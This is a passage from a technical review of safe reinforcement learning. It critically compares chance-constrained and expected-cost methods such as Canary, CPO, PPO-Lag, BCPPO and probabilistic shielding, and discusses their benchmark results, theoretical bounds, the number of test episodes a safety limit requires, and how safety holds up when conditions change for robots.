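Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept as many runs within the limit as Canary did and had a higher return, though the difference in return could be due to chance.

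The other methods mostly failed to meet their own constraints. CPO's target was exactly 2%, but it settled between 3% and 6%. A CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint, so CPPO and CVaR-CPO should have ended below 2%, but in EcoAnt they reached 4.8% and 3.8%. On IcyLake, CPPO went over budget more often than unconstrained PPO. The benchmark therefore tests how well each algorithm enforces its constraint, not how much return each constraint permits.

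Some of Canary's runs were also much worse than its average. On IcyLake its violation probability averaged 1.6%, but four of the 30 runs were over the limit. The published standard error of 0.7 percentage points implies that at least one run had a violation probability of about 9% or more.

Tangri and Calliess attribute Canary's reliability to a violation probability that is low on average and fluctuates little late in training. In EcoAnt, the standard deviation of these fluctuations was 0.14 percentage points for Canary and 0.42 for CPO. They link this steadiness to Cantelli's inequality, which allows less noisy estimates. However, a small probability has less room to fluctuate. As a share of each method's average violation probability, the fluctuations were larger for Canary than for CPO in EcoAnt (about 70% against 14%), PointGoal (55% against 52%) and IcyLake (44% against 24%). The steadiness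 may therefore come largely from the low violation probability, and CPO might also become steadier if it trained with a smaller ε.

An algorithm can also meet a chance constraint by using the gradient of the probability itself, at least when the limit is looser and episodes are short. In their 2023 navigation task, Chen and colleagues required 95% of episodes to be collision-free. Over five runs, the collision-free share, averaged over training, converged to about 95% with both of their gradient estimators. Training took 250,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The same number of 1,000-step episodes would take 250 million steps, about seven times as many as Spoor and colleagues used. In an earlier version of the task, with fixed penalties, Chen and colleagues needed up to 2 million episodes.

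### How much return the methods gave up

Canary earned only 6% of PPO's return in EcoAnt and PointGoal, and 67% in IcyLake. But PPO is a poor baseline because it exceeded the budget in more than half of its episodes on both robot tasks. A better baseline would be the highest return possible at a violation probability of 2%, which the experiments don't establish.

Relative to PPO, CPO lost about nine-tenths as much return as Canary in EcoAnt (1,118 compared with 1,240), and the proportion in PointGoal was similar. Most of the loss on these tasks is therefore not specific to Cantelli's inequality, although a better algorithm might still have avoided some of it.

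Differences in strictness explain at least part of the remaining gap in return. In EcoAnt, Canary's violation probability was a tenth of what the limit allowed, and its return was 40% of CPO's. On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO's violation probability averaged exactly 2.0%, with almost half its runs over the limit, and its return was 0.93, compared with 0.67 for Canary.

An engineer could recover some return by setting Canary's ε higher than the required limit. On IcyLake, its violation probability settled at between a quarter and a half of ε, so an ε between 4% and 8% might give a true 2% there. Cantelli's inequality would then guarantee only the higher limit, so the engineer would have to confirm the 2% by measurement. The right ε would also differ between tasks.

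The benchmark omits PPO-Lag and uses CPO only with the indicator cost, so it includes no method that limits expected cost. This matters most on PointGoal, where every constrained method lost more than 80% of PPO's return. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the original task, TRPO-Lag had the highest return of the five methods compared. Its cost averaged 110 in its worst tenth of episodes, so probably only around a tenth of its episodes would have exceeded a budget of 100. The two simulators differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a limit on expected cost might have come fairly close to meeting the chance constraint with a much smaller loss of return.

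The loss is also smaller when the reward itself favours safe behaviour. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the episode, with a required probability of 95%. The reward already penalises high speed. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 200 landings:

| Constraint | Episodes with speed always below 0.9 |
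|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Average number of unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| Probability, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Probability, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-Actor-Critic's return was close to that of the unconstrained policy. The method with the average limit had a lower return, similar to SPG-REINFORCE's.

The baseline had not met an equivalent limit, so this result is weaker evidence for constraining the probability than it seems. If the baseline had kept the average number of unsafe steps below 0.05 per episode, at least 95% of its episodes would have been safe, by Boole's inequality. Only 89.0% were, so either its limit was looser or training failed to meet it.

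Chen and colleagues also tested two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, in which a car replaces the Point robot. Here the expected-cost method was a Lagrangian version of DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, rather than PPO-Lag:

| Task | No constraint: return / safety | Expected-cost limit: return / safety | Probability limit: return / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 14.8 / 80.6% | 5.6 / 89.4% | 6.8 / 94.3% |
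| CarGoal1 | 17.7 / 79.9% | 7.9 / 89.4% | 14.6 / 99.1% |

On PointGoal1, the two constrained methods' returns differ by 1.1, with standard deviations of about 6, so the difference means little. The gain in return on CarGoal1 is more convincing. Safety on CarGoal1 without a constraint had a mean of 79.9% and a standard deviation of 39.9 points, almost the largest possible for that mean, so about a fifth of the results must have been near zero and the rest near 100%. Likewise, about a tenth of the expected-cost results were near zero. The probability limit apparently helped by avoiding a few complete failures, not by making typical policies safer. With ten trained policies per method, one or two failed training runs could account for the whole difference in safety.

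### A lower tail or just a lower average

Comparing PPO-Lag with tail-aware methods requires checking whether the tail of the cost distribution fell more than the mean. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares seven methods on five continuous-control tasks. PPO-Lag, CPO and FOCOPS limit expected cost, while CPPO, QR PPO and WCSAC use the tail or the full distribution. The seventh is the paper's own method, BCPPO.

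BCPPO is a version of PPO-Lag with a PID-controlled multiplier and five additional cost critics. Each critic starts from different random weights and trains on a random 80% of the data at each update. The policy update penalises actions for which the critics' predictions of future cost differ. Bachelier's option-pricing formula sets the size of the penalty, which with the default settings reduces to 0.0022 times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

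This penalty responds to missing data. When Hou and colleagues removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified that region better than when they removed the same amount of data without targeting a region. The penalty does not constrain the tail of the cost distribution, because the critics predict average future cost, and their predictions can all match for a well-explored action that causes a collision once in a hundred tries. The multiplier λ also scales both the penalty and the mean cost, so the penalty disappears whenever λ is zero.

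For the experiments, Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one,

$$c = c_a\lVert a\rVert^2 + c_b\,\mathbf 1\{\lVert o\rVert > 15\},$$

where a is the action, o is the vector of observations, and c_a and c_b are constants chosen for each environment. The first term is a small charge for effort. The second adds a jump in cost whenever the observation vector is longer than 15, which has no common physical meaning across the five robots and tasks. Driving through a hazard adds nothing to this cost, so the navigation results don't measure collision avoidance.

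Each method had five training runs of a million steps on each task, 175 runs in all. The costs below are averages per time step, and the last number in each cell is the cost of the worst of 20 test episodes:

| Task | BCPPO: return / mean / worst | CPPO: return / mean / worst | PPO-Lag: return / mean / worst | CPO: return / mean / worst | FOCOPS: return / mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 17.4 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 17.1 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 18.8 / 1.46 / 2.01 | 25.1 / 1.12 / 1.70 | 16.3 / 2.36 / 3.46 |
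| Button1 | 15.3 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 14.2 / 0.18 / 0.28 | 14.8 / 1.00 / 1.35 | 20.4 / 1.05 / 1.46 | 10.0 / 1.61 / 2.46 |
| Push1 | 0.7 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.2 / 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.4 / 0.44 / 1.33 | 0.3 / 0.69 / 1.46 | −0.3 / 2.29 / 6.20 |
| Hopper | 773 / 0.012 / 0.013 | 607 / 0.008 / 0.009 | 3,498 / 0.089 / 0.099 | 2,341 / 0.013 / 0.015 | 3,223 / 0.138 / 0.180 |
| Ant | 1,287 / 0.12 / 0.16 | 910 / 0.03 / 0.07 | 3,943 / 0.48 / 0.54 | 4,574 / 0.65 / 0.75 | 3,792 / 0.60 / 0.67 |

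PPO-Lag's worst episodes had far higher costs than BCPPO's on every task, but its average costs were also 4 to 12 times higher. On Goal1, the worst episode's cost was about 1.4 times the mean for both methods. On Button1 and Ant, BCPPO's worst episode was higher relative to its mean than PPO-Lag's was. PPO-Lag's tail was clearly worse relative to its mean only on Push1, where no method earned much return. BCPPO incurred less cost overall, but PPO-Lag might also have done so with a lower limit.

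The differences in return on Hopper and Ant probably come more from the software than from the constraints. PPO-Lag, CPO and FOCOPS came from OmniSafe, while Hou and colleagues wrote their own PPO code for BCPPO, CPPO and QR PPO. On Hopper, the three OmniSafe methods earned between 2,341 and 3,498, and the other three earned between 533 and 773. Ant shows the same split. BCPPO earned a third of PPO-Lag's return there, and the constraint can hardly explain the gap, because BCPPO's λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so it was almost always training for reward alone. On Hopper, CPO earned three times BCPPO's return with nearly the same cost in its worst episode, even though CPO limits only the mean cost.

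Hou and colleagues mainly claim that no other method had both a higher average return and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO was better on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals favoured it on both in only three of those.

The small number of test episodes is another weakness. With 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode, and if 2% of a policy's episodes go badly, about two tests in three will include none of them. Even so, 18 of the 175 trained policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in their worst episode. Policies that are safe on average but not in the tail therefore do occur in practice, though they were uncommon here.

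### What the optimiser contributes

Hou and colleagues also retrained BCPPO with individual parts removed, for half as many steps on three tasks. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects. Anti-windup, which stops the running sum of past overruns from growing while λ is at its upper or lower bound, helped more consistently. Without it, the cost of the worst episode rose on all three tasks, most of all on Button1 (from 0.41 to 0.67), but the five runs per setting varied too much for this to be conclusive. Anti-windup only affects how the mean cost is controlled, so PPO-Lag could use it too.

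Mestres and colleagues replaced the multiplier. Their method, RSGF-RL, estimates which policy changes would keep the constraint satisfied and takes the one closest to the change that would most improve the reward. In theory, the method limits how far the policy can violate the constraint during training. They compared it with PPO-Lag and CPO on a squatting task, in which a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot has to imitate a recorded human movement while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. They measured the violation probability directly, as the share of 10-second episodes with at least one violation.

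Over five training runs, RSGF-RL had fewer violations than PPO-Lag at a very similar reward, and it did better than CPO on both measures. PPO with a fixed penalty for violations performed about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight. The advantage of RSGF-RL over fixed-penalty PPO was therefore that it found a suitable policy without a search for that weight.

RSGF-RL trained on the discounted sum of step costs because constraining the probability of a violation directly tended to stall learning. Its violation rate was lower than PPO-Lag's, and that improvement must come from the update rule, the form of the step cost, the strictness of the limit or the tuning, not from a direct constraint on the probability.

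On three other tasks, RSGF-RL was compared only with PPO. In the walking task, the robot had to stay upright and balanced within set limits, and in the crawling task it had to keep its head and base no more than 0.2 metres above the ground. RSGF-RL violated these limits far less often than PPO, with similar reward on the walking task. In the last task, a small Crazyflie drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds, among obstacles that sometimes moved towards it. PPO was penalised for coming close to obstacles or hitting them, but it still gave up safety for return, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

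The learned policies also ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its limits, while PPO's policies violated them, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These tests show that the controllers transfer from simulation, but the main results don't include the number of hardware runs, so the tests can't support a claim about rare failures.

### Comparing methods at the same violation probability

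None of these experiments compares a method that trains on the tail with PPO-Lag tuned to the same violation probability. The squatting test comes closest, because RSGF-RL and PPO-Lag had similar rewards and differed only in their violation rates, but both trained on summed costs.

The navigation experiment by Chen and colleagues is still the cleanest test of the cost signal. When the share of safe episodes was equal, rewarding entirely safe episodes generally gave a higher return than rewarding safe steps. Both cases used the same kind of policy, so the comparison largely separates the benefit of the signal from that of a stricter limit, but only for a simple policy in a small, two-dimensional problem.

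The equivalent for PPO-Lag would be to keep the same PPO code and change only the cost. One set of runs would use steps in a hazard as the cost, another would use the indicator cost, and a third would use the quantities that Canary uses. The policies should have the same inputs, including the cost so far, and the same way of choosing actions. Otherwise a method could do better because it uses the coin-tossing policies of Shen and colleagues, for example, and not because of its constraint. Each version should also get the same number of training steps and tuning trials. Separate runs could then keep the cost fixed and change the update rule to measure what CPO or RSGF-RL adds.

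Each method needs to be trained with several limits, because the same nominal limit produces very different violation probabilities. PPO-Lag might train with mean limits of 25, 10, 5 and 1, and Canary with values of ε from 2% to 20%, with the test budget fixed. Plotting return against measured violation probability then gives one curve per method. If PPO-Lag reaches a violation probability of 2% with the same return as Canary, Canary's advantage in the published benchmark came only from its stricter limit. If PPO-Lag's return is lower there, training on the tail has a benefit that a lower mean limit can't provide. Tetteh and Fleming's single Hopper run with a stricter limit made PPO-Lag tail-safe and raised its return, which suggests that PPO-Lag could match Canary on locomotion tasks. The result is harder to predict on navigation tasks with many hazards, where their tail-aware methods also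 failed.

The tests also need enough episodes to tell the methods apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation probabilities of 2% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires nearly 4,000 episodes per policy. Results for individual training runs should accompany the averages, so that readers can tell a method that makes every policy slightly safer from one that only reduces how often training fails.

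## What can be guaranteed during training and checked afterwards

Even a long test measures only the policies that the engineer ran. Proofs can cover more, but readers can easily mistake one kind of guarantee for another. Some proofs concern the optimum, which is the best policy that satisfies the stated constraint. Others concern every policy that the algorithm passes through during training, which matters if a real robot does the learning. Still others concern the final policy that the engineer deploys. The hardest claim to support is that the final policy will stay safe when conditions change.

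The optimum satisfies its constraint by definition. Theorems about the optimum, such as the zero duality gap, can help an algorithm search for it, but they don't show that a particular training run has found it.

### Bounds on a single update

PPO-Lag has no bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit during training, but CPO has one for each update. CPO only has episodes from the current policy, so it must predict the mean cost of any new policy. It takes the current mean cost and adds the cost advantages of the actions the new policy would choose, averaged over the states the current policy visits. This prediction becomes inaccurate when the new policy visits different states. CPO therefore searches only a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between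 two distributions.

As Tangri and Calliess restate the result, a new policy with a predicted mean cost within the budget has a true mean cost of at most

$$d+K\alpha,\qquad K=\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where α is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors over many steps. The other is there because small changes in the actions can add up to a large change in which states the robot reaches.

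The table shows the bound for δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, with a cost of at most 1 per step:

| Discount factor γ | K | Possible overshoot of the budget | Highest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 14,100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite | no bound | the episode length |

At γ = 0.99, the bound is higher than the cost the robot would incur by spending every step in a hazard. A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but δ must shrink with the fourth power of 1 − γ to keep K constant. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore require a trust region about 10,000 times smaller, and training would slow down accordingly.

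CPO's bound applies to the violation probability only if the algorithm trains on an indicator cost. At K = 1,400, the bound is then useful only if α is below about 0.0007, because above that it exceeds 1.

Canary extends the argument to the squared cost. Write B for (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − m)², which is at most 0 when the policy meets the Cantelli constraint. If the update's predictions satisfy both of Canary's constraints, the true value of B is at most

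$$K\left(\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\alpha_2+2d\alpha+\frac{2\alpha}{\varepsilon}\Big(m_k+\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big)\right),$$

where m_k is the current mean cost and α₂ is the counterpart of α for the squared cost. Take d = 25, m_k = 20 and ε = 2%, with α, δ and γ = 0.99 as before. The last term alone comes to 420,000, which would allow a standard deviation of 93. A total cost between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so this bound rules nothing out either.

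When no policy in the trust region is predicted to satisfy both constraints, the theorem on B no longer applies. If the predicted mean is still within budget, the bound on the mean still holds. Otherwise the update can raise the mean by up to Kα above its previous value. Tangri and Calliess also show when an update avoids the region in which a policy provably violates the chance constraint. Avoiding that region is a much weaker guarantee than satisfying the constraint, because at ε = 2% the region starts only where the mean exceeds the budget by a seventh of the standard deviation.

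The Canary experiments used γ = 1, so K was infinite and neither bound applied. Both bounds also leave out errors in estimating costs and advantages from a limited batch.

### A bound for a whole training run

Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for RSGF-RL that holds for all the policies in a training run at once. Let V be the amount by which a policy exceeds its constraint, for example its violation probability minus ε. If the algorithm knew V and its gradient exactly and took small enough steps, a policy that started within the limit would stay within it after every update. In practice the algorithm has to estimate both from episodes. With high probability, V then stays at or below

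$$b+e+\frac{(\sqrt{n}\,b'+e)^2}{s},$$

where b is the bias in the estimate of V, b′ is the bias in each component of its gradient, n is the number of policy parameters and e is an allowance for sampling error. The constant s depends on the algorithm's settings and on how smoothly V changes with the policy. If the first policy is unsafe, its overrun shrinks towards this level.

Running more episodes reduces e, but the number required is very large because the proof has to bound the error in every component of the gradient. Suppose the policy has 100,000 parameters and each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1. For e = 0.01 and 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, the formula requires about 46 billion episodes per update. Because the chances of failure add up across updates, 95% confidence over the whole run requires 99.995% confidence in each update.

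Clipping, learned critics and repeated passes over the same batch, all common in PPO, make the estimates more stable but slightly biased, and more episodes do not reduce this bias. With 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 in each component makes √n·b′ about 0.32, and if s is 1 this alone raises the bound by 0.1. An engineer who knew the total could tighten the constraint by that amount and recover an exact guarantee, but a 2% limit cannot be tightened by ten percentage points.

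Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their humanoid and drone experiments do not meet these conditions. They use fewer episodes per update than the theory requires and different step sizes, and nobody has tight bounds on the estimators' biases. The height limit in the crawling task also changed during training, which the analysis does not directly cover. Even if a run met every condition, the guarantee would cover only the discounted sum of step costs, not the violation probability.

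### Blocking risky actions

A shield restricts which actions the agent can take, so it does not depend on what the policy has learned. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that enforces a safe-set chance constraint from the first training episode.

The method first computes each state's minimum risk, which is the lowest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. (In practice it computes a slight overestimate, since an underestimate would break the guarantee.) The agent then tracks an allowance, the violation probability still permitted from this point on, which starts at ε. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. Each new allowance must be at least that state's minimum risk, and their average, weighted by the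 probability of each next state, must not exceed the current allowance.

Suppose the robot has an allowance of 2% and can drive through a narrow gap. With probability 90% it reaches open ground, where it can avoid all further risk. With probability 10% it skids, and even the best policy then has a 30% chance of hitting something. The gap therefore requires an allowance of at least 0.1 × 30% = 3%, so the robot can't always take it. If a risk-free detour exists, the shield lets the robot take the gap with probability two-thirds, which makes the average risk 2%. If the risk after a skid were only 10%, the gap would require an allowance of 1%, and the robot could take it every time and keep some allowance for later.

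Since the allowances never increase on average, the total violation probability cannot exceed ε, whether or not the policy has been trained. If some policy has a violation probability strictly below the limit, the best shielded policy also approaches the best policy under the chance constraint as the estimates of minimum risk become exact.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO inside the shield on several gridworlds, a media-streaming buffer and a version of Pacman, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward on every task than PPO-Lag and CPO, which seemed to learn the constraints but not the tasks. But the runs lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, and the paper suggests that PPO-Lag and CPO converge slowly when a limit is very restrictive. With batches of 20,000 steps, which Spoor and colleagues used,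 the shortest run would include only one update of λ.

This guarantee requires the engineer to supply a finite-state model of everything that affects safety. The Pacman model could leave out the coins, which affect only the reward, but it still had more than 100,000 states. A robot's continuous positions and sensor readings would have to be approximated to fit this framework. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If skids were three times as common as the model assumed, an action calculated to use the full 2% allowance would have a true risk of 6%.

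### Certifying a policy chosen from data

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can make an unsafe policy look safe. Testing every policy separately is infeasible even in small problems. The power-grid problem of Lu and Yi has 176 states and three actions, so there are about 10⁸⁴ ways to assign one action to each state.

Their method checks the transitions instead. For each state and action, the learner samples the next state a fixed number of times and forms a confidence set of all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with the samples, including some that give weight to next states it has not yet seen. A Bellman equation over the state, the remaining budget and the time gives the violation probability as before, except that each step uses the probabilities in the set that make a violation most likely.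 Lu and Yi call the resulting upper bound on the violation probability a Bellman distributional certificate. If the true probabilities lie in all the confidence sets, the bound holds for every policy at once, so the learner can choose a policy after looking at the data without invalidating the bound.

The method keeps the calculation finite by rounding the budget down and every cost up, and by setting aside a small part of the budget for steps beyond a fixed horizon. Each approximation makes the method more likely to report a violation.

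Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is

$$k\,|S|\,|A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right).$$

The factor |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, each of which needs its own samples, and k is the largest number of possible next states for any pair.

The first term in brackets describes how much data is needed to learn to earn a good return. Δ is the permitted shortfall in return, and halving it quadruples the term. The same dependence on Δ appears in reinforcement learning without constraints and in some versions of the expected-cost problem.

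The second term comes from certifying safety. The theorem compares the learner's return with that of the best policy whose violation probability, under the rounded test, is below the limit by at least a safety margin ρ. The second term grows more slowly with γ than the first because an error in the transition probabilities can change a probability by at most 1, but the return by up to 1/(1 − γ).

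For γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the first term is 100 million. A margin of one percentage point makes the second term 1 million, so the chance constraint adds 1% to the number of samples. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the second term is also 100 million. The margin can't be larger than the limit, so a 0.1% limit at least doubles the number of samples in this case. Lu and Yi prove that no learner can use fewer samples in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In the power-grid problem, 5,000 samples for each combination were enough to find the best candidate in all 60 trials.

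The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, only a few possible outcomes for each action, and a learner that can sample from any state, which usually means having a simulator. It covers deterministic policies and assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy among those with a satisfactory certificate. Exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow. The theorem limits the number of samples needed but not the computing time.

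Lu and Yi also give a policy-gradient method that learns from whole episodes without estimating transition probabilities. Its optimisation guarantee is weaker, since it is only guaranteed to reach, on average, a point where small changes to the policy bring little improvement. It then tests the chosen policy on fresh episodes and returns "unresolved" if the measured violation rate is too close to the limit. An engineer could apply the same kind of test to a policy from PPO-Lag, Canary or any other method.

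### How many test episodes a limit requires

If a policy has violation probability p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after a test without violations:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean episodes therefore support a limit of 3% but not 2%. The 200 clean episodes of OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah support 1.5%.

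A test can also allow for some violations, as long as the engineer fixes the number of episodes in advance. These are the numbers needed to support each limit at 95% confidence:

| Limit on violation probability | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

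The shortest test, which requires 149 episodes without a violation, rejects many good policies. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% is well within a 2% limit, but it would pass this test only 22% of the time. A test of 1,000 episodes that allows up to 12 violations gives the same confidence, and the same policy would pass it about 79% of the time.

For a 2% limit, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula that Lu and Yi use requires about 74,000 episodes and accepts a measured rate of up to 1.5%. An exact binomial calculation supports the same decision with fewer than 2,500 episodes because it accounts for the small variance of rare events.

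Tests of this size are practical in simulation. Three thousand episodes of 1,000 steps are 3 million steps, less than a tenth of a training run in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues. The larger danger is reusing the test to choose a policy. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies, each with a true violation probability of 2%, and runs 149 episodes with each. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing without a violation, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The engineer can either retest the chosen policy on new episodes or require 297 episodes without a violation from each candidate.

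The result also applies only to the trained policy, not to the algorithm that produced it. All 30 of Canary's runs in EcoAnt stayed within the 2% limit, but 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% across training runs. An engineer who will retrain the policy after every software update also needs to know how often training could fail.

A limit on mean cost is no easier to verify than a chance constraint if rare episodes can have very high costs. After 100 episodes with no cost, the violation probability could still be 3%. If every violating episode had the maximum cost of 1,000, the mean would be about 30, above the usual limit of 25. The engineer would need about 120 episodes with no cost to rule out a mean above 25.

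### When conditions change

Expected-cost and chance constraints both average over a particular distribution of starting states, layouts and disturbances. If that distribution changes, a policy can break its limit even if its behavior stays the same. Suppose 10% of layouts are crowded, and a policy's violation probability is 15% in those and 0.5% in the rest. The overall probability is 1.95%, just within a 2% limit. If crowded layouts increase to 30% of layouts, it rises to 4.85%.

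The engineer can allow for some changes in advance. If no layout becomes more than three times as common as in the test, the violation probability can at most triple, so a policy tested to 0.5% will stay below 2%. This bound does not cover layouts or faults that the test never included. Mestres and colleagues trained with random friction, sensor errors and delays, which broadens the tested distribution, but the constraint still limits only the average over that distribution.

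*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks how a trained policy responds to small sensor errors. The robot crosses a 10 × 10 metre arena with eight obstacles. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision. The paper's method, VIA, limits the CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes.

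After training, a verification tool takes each state that the robot visited and computes bounds on the actions the network could output if every input were off by up to 0.01. The software then simulates nine actions spanning that range for one control interval, and the state passes if none of them leads to a collision. The bounds are rigorous, but the collision check covers only those nine actions over one interval. He et al. say the method does not prove that a whole run is safe. It also takes about 2.5 seconds per state and works only for small networks, in this case with layers of 26 units.

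All the methods in the comparison are built on TD3. RCPO, like PPO-Lag, limits the mean cost through a penalty with an adjustable weight.

| Method | Limit | Mean cost | Collisions | States that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lag | mean cost | 3.52 | 36.0% | 94.3% |
| RCPO | mean cost | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 1.79 | 12.0% | 95.6% |
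| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.22 | 24.0% | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest mean cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and more states that passed the check. The evidence for this mismatch between cost and collisions is weak, because the evaluation used ten pairs of start and goal positions and five training runs per method, and both methods' collision rates had standard deviations of 4.9 percentage points. Among the other constrained methods, a higher mean cost always went with more collisions. The check isn't a reliable substitute for counting collisions either, since unconstrained TD3 passed it more often than RCPO but collided nearly four times as often.

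Comparing two settings of VIA is more informative about the constraint, because the algorithm stays the same. When the CVaR limit covered the worst 90% of episodes, which is close to limiting the mean, 12% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 1.7% when it covered the worst 10%. If the cost limit stayed at 10 in both cases, the second constraint was also much stricter, so focusing on the worst episodes may not explain the whole difference.

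He and colleagues then ran VIA's policy 500 times on a real Clearpath Jackal robot, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. The share of states that passed the check hardly changed, at 99.2%, but collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. Sensor errors larger than 0.01 or delays in the motors could cause collisions that the check doesn't cover. Also, at about 90 states per run, a pass rate of 99.2% leaves an average of 0.7 failing states in each run. An engineer would have to count collisions on the real robot to support a limit on them, and 500 runs without any would have supported a limit of 0.6%.
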